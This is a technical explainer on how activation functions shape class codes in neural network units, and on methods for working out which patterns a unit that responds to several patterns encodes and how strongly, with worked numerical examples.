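Even in a layer with plenty of units, the activation function influences which classes share a unit and how many units respond to the same ones. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, worked this out for wide networks and checked it on small sets of images. They call the set of classes that activate a unit its code. With three classes, a unit with the code 1-1-0 fires for the first two, and a unit with the code 1-0-0 fires only for the first. The codes in a layer together make up its coding scheme, which differed for the three activation functions they studied:

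| Activation function | Coding scheme | What the units do |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: passes on the pre-activation unchanged | Analog | All units respond to all classes, at different strengths |
| Sigmoidal: rises smoothly from 0 and levels off at 1 | Redundant | A large group of units shares each code |
| ReLU | Sparse | A few very active units have codes, often for one class each, and the rest respond much the same to every class |

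The 2025 journal version, in *Nature Communications*, adds that in these schemes an image's class dominates each unit's response to it.

### Networks drawn at random from those that fit

The theory describes a typical network that fits the training data, rather than the outcome of one training run. It assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. This distribution, called the posterior, gives higher probability to settings with low squared error on the training images and small weights. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky penalize errors so heavily that nearly all the probability belongs to networks that fit every training image, and among those, networks with smaller weights are more probable. Drawing a network from the posterior is like training for a very long time with weight decay and a little added noise.

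The researchers scale the output to rule out lazy training, in which the hidden units stay almost random. A class score adds up N activations, each multiplied by its output weight. If the activations are unrelated to the weights, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum is only about √N. Dividing by √N, a common choice, still leaves a score of about 1 in size. Dividing by N leaves about 1/√N, or 0.03 for 1,000 units, so the network can reach a score of 1 only if the activations line up with the output weights. Very large output weights could also raise the score to 1, so the researchers' theory includes a penalty on them that increases with the size of the training set.

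### Why the three activation functions lead to different codes

Linear units do not tend to specialize in single classes. If we replace two activations h₁ and h₂ with (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2, and change the output weights in the same way, the scores and the sum of the squared weights stay the same. A layer with one unit per class is therefore no more probable than any of its rotated versions, and in nearly all of those, units respond to a mixture of classes. In the simplest case, with mutually orthogonal images, equally common classes and target scores of 1 and 0, a unit's average activation for a class is proportional to its output weight for that class. For example, a unit with output weights of 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5 for three classes has average activations in those proportions.

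A sigmoidal unit's output can't exceed 1, so a single unit needs an output weight of at least 12 to contribute 12 to a sum, and the square of that weight is at least 144. Twelve fully active units with output weights of 1 contribute the same amount, and their squared weights add up to only 12. The extra units also need incoming weights, but the penalty on squared output weights strongly favors spreading the contribution across several units.

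The theory also explains why these units fall into distinct groups. The probability of a unit's output weights falls exponentially with the number of training images times a function of those weights. With many images, only weights near the function's lowest points remain probable. The function has several such points, each with its own code, separated by high barriers. A unit in the last hidden layer therefore keeps its code however long the sampling continues. In a network with two hidden layers, units in the first layer change codes, but the overall scheme stays the same.

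A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit. If a unit's incoming weight vector has length s and its output weight is s, its contribution can grow as s², and its squared weights add up to 2s². A contribution of 12 therefore requires squared weights totaling 24, whether one unit or twelve provide it. If both kinds of weight are penalized equally, spreading the contribution over more units doesn't reduce the penalty, and concentrating it in a few leaves the others free to vary. Many more networks therefore have the concentrated form, which is probably why sampling favors it. In the theory, both the activations and the output weights of a few units grow as √N, so their product cancels the division by N. The remaining units all share one code, which carries little information about the class.

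### Identifying three classes with two-class units

A 1-1-0 unit can't distinguish the first class from the second, but units with different two-class codes can together. Suppose the classes are 0, 1 and 2, and there is one group of units for each of the codes 1-1-0, 1-0-1 and 0-1-1. Each group adds 0.5 to the scores of the two classes marked 1 in its code and subtracts 0.5 from the score of the third.

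| Class of the image | Groups that fire | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1-1-0 and 1-0-1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1-1-0 and 0-1-1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1-0-1 and 0-1-1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For an image of class 0, both active groups raise the score for class 0, while their effects on classes 1 and 2 cancel. Each class leaves exactly one group inactive, so the inactive group also identifies the class.

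Van Meegen and Sompolinsky found these codes in an artificial task with 500 sigmoidal units and 500 mutually orthogonal inputs, half in class 0 and a quarter in each of the other two classes. The target score was 1 for the right class and 0.5 for the wrong ones. Most units had one of the three two-class codes, and a small group had the code 1-1-1, responding to all three classes. Three codes would have been enough, and the equations also have solutions with only three, but those are much less probable.

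The codes changed when the researchers changed the target for the wrong classes and left the inputs alone:

| Target for wrong classes | Codes among the sigmoidal units |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | All six one-class and two-class codes |
| 0.3 | The three two-class codes and 1-0-0 |
| 0.4 | The three two-class codes |
| 0.5 | The three two-class codes and 1-1-1 |

The output weights help explain this trend. Let y be the target for the wrong classes. With three one-class groups, each group contributes 1 to its own class and y to each of the others, and the squares of these contributions sum to 1 + 2y². With three two-class groups, each contributes 0.5, 0.5 and y − 0.5, whose squares sum to 0.75 − y + y². The sum for two-class groups is smaller by (y + 0.5)², a difference that grows from 0.36 at y = 0.1 to 1 at y = 0.5. This calculation leaves out the incoming weights and the unequal class sizes, so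 we can't use it to predict exactly when a code disappears.

### Results on digits and photographs

For MNIST, van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained sigmoidal and ReLU networks on 100 images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Each network had one hidden layer of 100 units and targets of 1 and −0.5. The sigmoidal units formed large groups with one-class or two-class codes. In the ReLU network, three strongly active units each responded to one digit. Unlike in the artificial tasks, the two networks had the same targets as well as the same images, so the activation function must account for the difference. At a target of −0.5, the saving from two-class groups is zero, which fits the sigmoidal units having both kinds of code.

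The codes carried over to test images, although some of these images activated the sigmoidal units in unexpected ways. A linear network with two hidden layers also kept its graded responses. The researchers measured squared error on 1,000 test images rather than the share of digits classified correctly. All three networks had lower errors than the theoretical prediction for wide networks with random features. Most of the improvement came from smaller differences between sampled networks. Their average prediction was hardly better, and for linear networks it was identical.

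A network can have clear class codes on its training images without having learned anything general about the classes. In sigmoidal networks trained on 100 grayscale images from the first three classes of CIFAR-10, the units again had clear codes on the training images, but on test images the codes disappeared and the predictions were almost random. With all ten classes, all 50,000 training images and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, the codes carried over to test images to varying degrees. Accuracy reached 45 percent, which is well above the 10 percent expected by chance but poor for this dataset.

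### What remains under ordinary training

The theory covers fully connected networks trained with squared error, and for ReLU it covers only one hidden layer. Ordinary classifiers usually have convolutional layers and use cross-entropy, and their weights are not sampled. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky tested whether sampling matters by running gradient descent without noise on the artificial task. Sigmoidal networks arrived at the same codes, apart from a few units in some runs. ReLU networks first developed codes across all their units and then became sparser, but no run reached the three-unit solution. The researchers think these networks got stuck in local minima that noise would have helped them escape. They also suspect that the codes depend on setting the weight decay according to the size of the training set, which is uncommon in practice. A ReLU classifier trained in the usual way may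 therefore keep many units that respond to several classes.

*Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) compares ReLU with tanh, a sigmoidal function that runs from −1 to 1, in networks trained by ordinary gradient descent with cross-entropy. The inputs came from four clusters, two for each of two classes. Tanh units came to treat the two clusters of a class alike, in effect forming a union of them. ReLU units varied more, and many of them favored a single cluster.

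The slope of the activation function explains the difference. Gradient descent multiplies each image's contribution to the weight update by the slope at the unit's pre-activation. If a tanh unit has a pre-activation of 2 for one cluster and 0.5 for another cluster of the same class, the slopes are 0.07 and 0.79. With equal errors, the second cluster contributes eleven times as much, and the unit's response to it catches up. For ReLU, the slope is 0 when the unit doesn't fire, so a unit that starts out firing for only one of the clusters gets no updates from images of the other and doesn't learn to respond to them.

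Alleman and colleagues tested this explanation by capping ReLU at 1. Networks with the capped function behaved almost exactly like tanh networks, so leveling off at the top seems to be the main cause. They also trained a small convolutional network and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset, STL-10, after merging the ten classes into five pairs. The final hidden layer again reflected the merged labels more closely with tanh than with ReLU, though the size of the effect varied. These measurements are of whole layers, not of how many classes activate each unit.

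However, ReLU units don't always specialize. Those in the networks of Li, Pan and colleagues blended all the clusters in their class. The starting weights can also affect specialization, even when they don't change what the network initially computes. Multiplying a ReLU unit's output weight by 10 and dividing its incoming weights by 10 leaves its contribution unchanged, but its incoming weights then change direction faster during training. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, used this rescaling to compare networks whose eight units all started with the same direction and the same contribution. When the units had the same balance between output and incoming weights, they all learned the target pattern and shared it equally. When one unit had a relatively large output weight and the other seven had relatively small ones, that unit learned the pattern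 alone. It removed the error that would have kept the others learning, and their contributions shrank to zero.

Both networks ended up making the same predictions. Wang proves the result for a single pattern, so it concerns how many units carry that pattern and doesn't cover units that carry several. In experiments with two competing patterns, though, changing only this balance also changed which unit learned which pattern.

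Weight decay further limits how many different units a layer can have. According to *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), a layer trained with weight decay has only a finite number of non-identical units, however wide it is. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that gradient descent on small batches of data with weight decay lines up the incoming weights and biases of ReLU units along a limited number of directions. All the units along one direction act as a single unit. Such a layer may therefore look redundant or sparse, depending on whether one counts units with the same code or distinct directions.

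### Whether networks need class-selective units

If one-class units were important for accuracy, discouraging them should make a classifier worse. Researchers had previously tested their importance by switching off single units in trained networks, with conflicting results. This method can mislead, because other units may duplicate the missing one, and because it can't show whether the network needed to learn such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead changed the training objective of convolutional networks. For each unit, which here means one filter averaged over all positions, they computed

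selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the average activation for the class that activates the unit most and μ_rest is the average over the other classes. They then added a term to the objective that either penalized or rewarded the average selectivity of the hidden layers.

A unit that fires for only one class has a selectivity of 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes has a selectivity of 0. For a unit that fires equally for two classes, selectivity depends on the total number of classes. With three classes, such a unit (1-1-0) has a selectivity of (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 1/3. With ten classes the value is 0.8, and with 200 it is 0.99. On a dataset with many classes, a disjunctive unit for two classes therefore counts as highly selective.

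| Network and dataset | Change in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6 to 53.6 percent |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 2.5 times | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20 times | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 10 times | Fell by about 1 point |

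Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward that Leavitt and Morcos tried lowered accuracy significantly, and the largest brought it down to about 25 percent. They trained 20 networks for each setting, so random differences in the starting weights are unlikely to explain the drop.

These networks don't need highly class-selective units in their hidden layers, and more selectivity than they normally learn does harm. But the experiment doesn't show that disjunctive units improve accuracy. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, and an on/off unit would fire for about 97 of them at a selectivity of 0.35 and about 128 at 0.22. The penalty thus favored units with very broad responses, and a unit that detects grass or a curved edge could respond that broadly without combining several patterns. The penalty also reduced the selectivity of the most selective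 weighted combinations of units, so it changed what the layers represented as well as how they divided it among units. Either change could have caused the gain in accuracy.

The role of class-selective units also changes during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity in early and intermediate layers rises sharply during the first few passes through the data, then soon falls. Switching off selective units does much more damage during this period than later. The study concludes that these units help training to succeed and that those in the finished network are largely left over from this early phase. However, Leavitt and Morcos's networks trained well with a penalty on selectivity, so early class-selective units may be helpful but not necessary.

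The numbers of selective and mixed units both increase with network size. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for units with matching responses in independently trained models, including vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The number of matching units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many units has only about three to five times as many matching ones. The matching units became more selective as models grew, while the rest, a growing share of the total, remained less selective. The study measured selectivity for features in general rather than for classes, and it didn't test whether the mixed units contribute to the larger models' accuracy.

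## Telling from activations which pattern counts for more

Activations give only a rough idea of how much of each pattern a disjunctive unit contains, because they also depend on the bias, the patterns' sizes and how much the patterns overlap. If we know the patterns, we can correct for these influences by solving a small set of equations. In real networks we usually have to find the patterns first, and many standard methods use only the images that activate a unit most, where the weaker pattern may never appear.

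### Solving for the coefficients

The unit in the six-pixel example has weights made of 0.6 of pattern A and 0.3 of pattern B. Its weighted sums are 2.1 for A and 1.5 for B, so with a bias of −0.5 its activations are 1.6 and 1.0. The order is right, but the ratio is 1.6, while the ratio of the coefficients is 2. Other biases give other ratios:

| Bias | Activation for A | Activation for B | Ratio |
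|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| −0.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| −0.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| −1.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 |

The ratio is correct at −0.9, but only by coincidence. To recover the coefficients at any of these biases, we subtract the bias from each activation, which gives back 2.1 and 1.5. Each pattern has three pixels and they share one, so the unknown coefficients c_A and c_B must satisfy

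3c_A + c_B = 2.1

c_A + 3c_B = 1.5

Three times the lower equation minus the upper one gives 8c_B = 2.4. So c_B is 0.3, and c_A is 0.6.

The same method works for any number of patterns P₁, P₂ and so on. Let sᵢ be the activation for pattern i minus the bias, and let G be the matrix of dot products, with Pᵢ·Pⱼ in row i and column j. For black-and-white patterns, each entry counts the pixels that two patterns share, and the diagonal holds each pattern's own pixel count. Then

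s = Gc, and therefore c = G⁻¹s

The equations have a unique solution as long as no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. A trained unit's weights also contain other things, such as remnants of the random initial values. In that case, the solution is the weighted sum of patterns closest to the weight vector, measured by the sum of squared differences.

Patterns that overlap heavily make the result less reliable. If two patterns have n pixels each and share m of them, subtracting one equation from the other gives

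s_A − s_B = (n − m)(c_A − c_B)

Suppose one of the sums is off by 0.1, perhaps because the test image was slightly damaged. The difference between the coefficients then shifts by 0.01 if the two ten-pixel patterns share no pixels, and by 0.1 if they share nine.

### A weaker pattern with more pixels

The last equation also shows that for two patterns of equal size, the one with the higher activation always has the higher coefficient. This isn't always true for patterns of different sizes. If A lights two pixels and B lights five others, with the same coefficients of 0.6 and 0.3, the weighted sums are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for A and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for B. B therefore activates the unit more, although its coefficient is half as large. With a bias of −1.3, the unit would respond only to B.

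Which pattern counts for more depends on whether we want to know what the unit has stored or predict when it fires. To find out what it has stored, we compare coefficients, which measure how much each pixel of a pattern matters. Erasing one pixel of A lowers the weighted sum by 0.6, while erasing one pixel of B lowers it by 0.3. To predict when the unit fires, we compare the weighted sums themselves, which measure how strongly each complete pattern drives it.

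### Unknown biases, silent patterns and missing ones

Anyone with access to the network's parameters can look up the bias. Anyone without access can work it out by dimming a pattern. At half brightness, A's activation falls from 1.6 to 0.55. Halving the brightness halves the weighted sum but leaves the bias unchanged, so the drop of 1.05 is half of A's sum. The sum is therefore 2.1 and the bias is −0.5. The activations for A and B at full brightness aren't enough, because there are three unknowns: the two weighted sums and the bias. Blending A and B adds no information, since the blend's pre-activation is an average of theirs. A blank image doesn't reveal the bias if it is negative, because the activation is then zero whatever its size.

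ReLU causes a similar problem when a pattern is too weak to activate the unit alone. At a bias of −1.6, the activation is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. From the zero we can tell only that B's weighted sum is at most 1.6, so c_B could be anything up to about 0.34, including negative values. Reading the pre-activation solves this. If that isn't possible, we can add B to an image of A, which raises the activation from 0.5 to 1.1. The rise of 0.6 comes from the two pixels that only B has, so c_B is 0.3.

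These tricks are exact only in the first layer. In deeper layers the equations still hold if we replace the pixels with the activations of the layer below, but dimming or combining images doesn't scale or combine those activations in the same way.

An untested pattern distorts the other coefficients. Suppose the weights also contain 0.4 of a pattern C, which lights pixels 5 and 6. The weighted sums are now 2.1 for A and 1.9 for B, because B includes pixel 5. Solving for A and B alone gives 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.6 and 0.3, so part of C appears as extra B. With the fitted weights and a bias of −0.5, C wouldn't activate the unit, but its actual activation is 0.6. Testing predictions on images not used in the fit can therefore expose a missing pattern. For a first-layer unit, subtracting the fitted patterns from the weight image can also expose it. Here the largest remainder is 0.4, on pixel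 6.

### Activation is not the same as effect on the answer

A unit's output weight for a class is the same for every pattern, so if A activates the unit 1.6 times as much as B, it also changes each class score 1.6 times as much through this unit. Whether that changes the network's answer depends on the other units. Suppose the unit's activation is 1.6 on images of A and 1.0 on images of B, its output weight for the correct class is 0.5, and that class leads by 5 points on images of A but by only 0.3 on images of B. If the other scores stay the same, removing the unit lowers the correct score by 0.8 on images of A, which are still classified correctly, and by 0.5 on images of B, which are then misclassified. B also accounts for most of the unit's total activation if it appears ten times as often as A.

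*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes an experiment in which removing a single snow-detecting unit from a scene classifier reduced its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent. Mu and Andreas studied a unit that strongly supports the class "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The igloo changed the answer because the unit passes on the same signal for an igloo as for a clean room. The other networks they tried didn't make this mistake on the same picture.

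### Histograms, and why the strongest examples mislead

An activation histogram counts how many images in a dataset fall into each range of activations. For a disjunctive unit, it shows one hump per pattern only if the patterns' average activations are far enough apart relative to their spread. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images of A and 10,000 of B, with activations normally distributed around 1.6 for A and 1.0 for B. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the histogram has two humps. If both are 0.4, the humps merge into one, because two normal humps of equal size and spread stay distinct only when their centers are more than two standard deviations apart. Plotting a separate histogram for each class avoids this problem but requires labels.

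In the same example, the images that activate the unit most rarely show the weaker pattern. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the top 100 images all have activations above about 2.06. That is more than five standard deviations above B's average, so the expected number of B images at that level is 0.0005. Making B a hundred times as common raises this to only 0.05. Even the top 2 percent of the original dataset would be almost all images of A. But about 97 percent of the images with activations between 0.8 and 1.2 are of B, so we have to sample from the middle of the range to find the weaker pattern.

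Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, divided each ResNet-50 unit's activations into eight equal ranges and plotted which classes made up each range. Unit 136 in the last group of convolutional layers activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals, so a description based only on its highest-activating images would miss the animals. Unit 140 responds to birds in every range, but the kind of bird differs between ranges, so it looks more like a union over cases.

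About a tenth of ImageNet's classes are dogs, so if a tenth of the images in an activation range show dogs, that isn't evidence that the unit responds to them. Some of the dogs may also be standing in snow, so testing dogs on other backgrounds would strengthen the case that the unit responds to two patterns.

Oikarinen and Weng tested whether lower activations affect ResNet-50's performance by setting each unit to zero in turn and measuring how accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. They then calculated how much of each unit's total effect, counting both helpful and harmful changes, came from the images that activated it most.

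| Images included | Share of effect, all units | Share of effect, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 14% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 39% |
| Top half | 77% | 85% |

The top 100 images each have about seven times the average effect, but they are only 0.2 percent of all the images, so together they account for very little of the unit's total effect. The table doesn't show how much of the rest comes from another pattern, since weaker versions of the main pattern also produce lower activations.

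Top images can also make a unit seem easier to understand than it is. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) gave an image-comparison program the nine images that activate a unit most and had it guess which of two new images activates the unit more. The program was less accurate when the new images came from less extreme parts of the unit's activation range. They score a unit's interpretability by how similar its top five images are, so a disjunctive unit could get a high score if none of those five shows its weaker pattern.

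### Averaging the images that activate a unit

Averaging uses every image that activates a unit, not just those that activate it most strongly. Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, trained a network on MNIST with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. For each hidden unit, they averaged the training images for which its weighted sum plus bias was at least zero, then subtracted the average of the rest. The resulting map is red where the images that activate the unit have more ink on average than the others, and blue where they have less.

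Yerrapati and colleagues also plotted the output weights of the 16 units in the last hidden layer. Several units support more than one digit. Unit 6 supports 0 and 1, unit 2 supports 1 and 6, and unit 3 supports 3 and 6. Unit 5 counts against 0, 1 and 6. They conclude that the network recognizes each digit by a combination of supporting and opposing units. They don't measure how accurately the maps predict activations.

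An average of this kind shows how common each pattern is among the images that activate the unit, not how much of it the weights contain. Suppose that a dataset has 100 images of A and 300 of B, and that our six-pixel unit has a bias of −0.5, so it fires for all of them. The average is

0.25 A + 0.75 B = (0.25, 0.25, 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0)

B looks three times as strong as A, although the weights contain twice as much of A. Multiplying each image by its activation before averaging doesn't correct this, because B still contributes 300 × 1.0 and A only 100 × 1.6. Comparing the average activation of each class works better, because that average doesn't depend on how many images the class has. These averages can then go into the equations for the coefficients.

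The map can also make an OR unit hard to tell from an AND unit. If A and B are equally common and never appear together, an OR unit's average has four half-bright pixels and one fully bright one. In a dataset where A and B do appear together, an AND unit's average has five fully bright pixels. In averages of handwritten digits, though, half-bright ink may come from an OR or from variation in where people put a stroke.

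### A separate picture for each pattern

Feucht and Bau trace the idea of optimizing an image to activate a unit back to Dumitru Erhan's work in 2009. Erhan treated images as vectors and searched among all those of a fixed length for the one that activates a unit most. In an MNIST network, this produced lines and curves for units in early layers and whole digits for units in late ones.

We can compute the optimized image for a first-layer unit without a search. If we fix the image's length, the optimum is the rescaled weight vector, so it contains A and B in a ratio of two to one. If we instead let each pixel range from 0 to 1, the best image has pixels 1 to 5 fully on. A and B then appear equally bright, so the image doesn't show which pattern has the higher coefficient.

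In deeper layers, a single optimized image can show an unnatural mixture of patterns. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, tried to produce one clear picture for each pattern, which they call a facet. They worked with a version of AlexNet and began with its output units, each of which stands for a class:

1. They took the roughly 1,300 training images of a class and recorded the activations of 4,096 units in a late hidden layer for each image.
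2. They compressed these activations to two dimensions and divided the images into ten clusters.
3. They averaged the 15 images nearest the center of each cluster.
4. They used each average, instead of random noise, as the starting point for optimization.

For the "grocery store" unit, this gave images of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a storefront seen from the parking lot. The network classified some of the produce images as "custard apple" or "fig" with more confidence than as "grocery store". For "bell pepper", it gave separate images of red, yellow and green peppers.

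Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 2 percent of validation images that most activated each hidden unit. In every layer they found units that respond to several patterns, with more patterns in higher layers. But they fixed the number of clusters in advance, and a pattern whose images don't reach the top 2 percent has no cluster. The pictures generated from the clusters also don't show how strongly the unit responds to each pattern. Comparing its activations on the original photographs in each cluster would show this better.

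### Logical descriptions with OR

The logical formulas of Mu and Andreas can name several patterns at once. Their search starts with single concepts and adds one term at a time, keeping the ten formulas that best match the unit's active regions. A formula's score is the area it shares with the active regions, divided by the total area the two cover together. The average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. For unit 106, the best single label was "bullring", which scored 0.05. The best ten-term formula scored 0.17 and listed tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, which suggests that the unit detects sports fields in general.

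You can't tell from a formula such as "A OR B" which pattern is stronger, and the scoring can leave out the weaker one. Suppose a unit's active regions cover 100 pixels. Concept P covers 150 pixels, 60 of them active, and concept Q covers 400 other pixels, 20 of them active.

| Formula | Shared area | Area that either covers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 190 | 0.32 |
| P OR Q | 80 | 570 | 0.14 |

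A fifth of the active area lies in Q, but adding Q more than halves the score, so the search rejects it. A concept that doesn't overlap with the existing formula raises the score only if the ratio of its active area to its inactive area exceeds the current score. A pattern that only occasionally activates the unit strongly will often fail this test.

Mu and Andreas also count only the top 0.5 percent of activations as active. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) instead divides each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges and searches for a formula of up to three concepts for each range. In a ResNet18, unit 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Unit 455 responds to streets, and the settings become more specific as the activation rises.

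La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85 percent of 128 units polysemantic over all five ranges, compared with the 31 percent that Mu and Andreas found using only the highest activations. Part of the increase comes from the method, because a unit counts as not polysemantic only if all five of its formulas are related. La Rosa and colleagues also note that this judgment is subjective.

The lowest range rarely has a specific meaning. For 93 percent of units, the formula for this range was a default such as "black OR blue OR grey", which the search also returns for untrained networks. The same happened for 37 percent of units in the next range and almost never in higher ranges. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that the lower ranges affect predictions about as much as the narrow top range. A range may therefore affect predictions without corresponding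 to any concept on the list.

Some formulas are wrong because the search stops too early or because the dataset lacks the images to test them. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that always finds the best-scoring formula. The usual search had returned a different formula for 9 percent of units in a ResNet18, 23 percent in AlexNet and 39 percent in a DenseNet161. The gain in score was small, from 0.073 to 0.077 on average in the ResNet18, but the meaning could change. One unit had the formula "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which implies that a ball pit in a dining room wouldn't activate it, but the dataset has no such image. The better formula, "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", has the same score and doesn't rule out that case.

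Explanations are also limited to the concepts on the list. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) lets users name any concepts and uses a segmentation model to mark them in the images. For the highest of five activation ranges, the average score was 0.079 with the model's annotations and 0.070 with human ones. Users can also add concepts after seeing the first results. If they suspect that a unit labeled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails, they could add "vertical rails" and check whether it fits better.

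### Weighted sums of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng describe units with weighted sums instead of logical formulas. Their description of unit 136, for example, begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To predict a unit's activation for an image, they multiply each concept's weight by the probability that the concept is present, then add the products. They get the probabilities either from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fit the weights to activations of all strengths, then select at most ten concepts, stopping earlier if another would add little.

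Fitting all the weights together corrects for concepts that appear together, much as the matrix G corrects for shared pixels. Take our six-pixel unit at a bias of −0.5 and a dataset with one image of A, one of B, one of both and one blank. The activations are 1.6, 1.0, 2.2 and 0. A is in two images whose activations add up to 3.8, and one of these also contains B. The best-fitting weights k_A and k_B therefore satisfy

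2k_A + k_B = 3.8

k_A + 2k_B = 3.2

The solution is about 1.47 for A and 0.87 for B. These weights measure how much each complete pattern raises the activation, not how much of that pattern the unit's weight vector contains. In the earlier case, where A has two pixels and B has five, the same calculation gives 0.87 for A and 1.17 for B, so the larger pattern again gets the larger weight despite its lower coefficient.

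On new images, the predictions for the last group of layers in ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations when SigLIP supplied the probabilities, compared with 0.19 for the best of three earlier methods. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in a unit's activation. In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and scored how well this preserved the network's error, where 0 is no better than always using the unit's average activation and 1 is perfect. Their predictions scored 0.07, and the earlier methods scored at most 0.02. The weights can suggest which concepts matter most to a unit, but they leave most of the variation in its activation unexplained.

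*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids this loss of accuracy by dividing the unit itself. Like *PURE*, it clusters the inputs that activate the unit most by what caused the activation, but the clustering method determines the number of clusters. It then splits the unit's incoming weights and bias among subunits, one per cluster, so that their pre-activations always add up to the original. Each weight goes to the subunit for the cluster where its contribution clearly dominates, or is split equally among all subunits if there is no such cluster. Clustering more of the top inputs can bring in weaker patterns.

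Even when the sum is exact, the coefficients can be wrong. In the six-pixel unit, pixels 1 and 2 go to A's subunit and pixels 4 and 5 to B's. Pixel 3 has a weight of 0.9, of which 0.6 comes from A and 0.3 from B. An equal split gives each subunit 0.45. If the method uses a low threshold for dominance, it assigns the whole 0.9 to B, because pixel 3 makes up a larger part of the unit's response to B than of its response to A.

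## Reading the logic off signs and biases when the formula is known

When we train a network on a known logical formula, we can check our description of a unit because we know which inputs the units should combine. We can't do this with an ordinary classifier, where we have no known formula to compare against. Adler and colleagues trained small networks on such formulas and then tried to work out each formula from the weights. They mostly ignored the exact size of a weight and looked at whether it was positive, negative or close to zero.

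### Eight ANDs spread over sixteen units

Their main network has 16 on/off inputs, x₀ to x₁₅, a hidden layer of 16 ReLU units and one output unit. The formula puts the inputs into pairs and is true when both members of at least one pair are on:

(x₃ AND x₁₁) OR (x₉ AND x₁₃) OR (x₂ AND x₆) OR (x₀ AND x₄) OR (x₅ AND x₁₂) OR (x₇ AND x₁₅) OR (x₈ AND x₁₀) OR (x₁ AND x₁₄)

Each AND in the formula is called a clause. Training used 30,000 random inputs, each with two to six variables on. About half of the inputs made the formula true, and the network only had to output true or false.

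The first-layer weights form a grid with one row per hidden unit and one column per input, which looks like noise in its original order. Adler and colleagues put the columns of paired inputs side by side and kept only the rows of units with positive output weights. In every remaining row, the two weights of each pair were almost identical. For example, inputs 3 and 11 both have positive weights to units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and inputs 9 and 13 both have positive weights to units 0, 6, 8 and 14.

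The researchers call such a set of units the clause's code, and the whole arrangement feature channel coding. All the inputs of a clause have positive weights to the same units. Each of those units computes the AND separately, with a negative bias so that one input isn't enough to activate it. Two of the three researchers had earlier designed a network like this by hand, and they wanted to know whether gradient descent would find anything similar.

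The codes overlap, so the units are disjunctive. Unit 4 belongs to the codes of four clauses (3 with 11, 0 with 4, 7 with 15, and 1 with 14), so it has positive weights from eight inputs. If those weights were equal and any two of them could overcome the bias, the unit would respond to 28 pairs of inputs, of which four are clauses and 24 are hybrids, such as x₃ with x₄. The argument about threshold functions applies here too, so no choice of weights would let the unit respond to all four clauses and exclude every hybrid.

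The network distinguishes clauses from hybrids by how many units respond. Inputs 3 and 11 share six units, while inputs 3 and 4 share only two (units 0 and 4). Overlap does little harm as long as no two codes share many units.

Overlapping solutions may simply outnumber separate ones, but the formula doesn't force units to share. Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, trained a different kind of network, a convex one, on formulas where each variable appears once. Its units lined up with single clauses, although many other solutions also fitted the training data perfectly.

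### Units that count against the formula

The output unit converts its weighted sum of the hidden activations into a probability. It has no bias in this network, so any positive sum means "true". The two units that wrongly respond to x₃ with x₄ would cause an error if nothing offset them.

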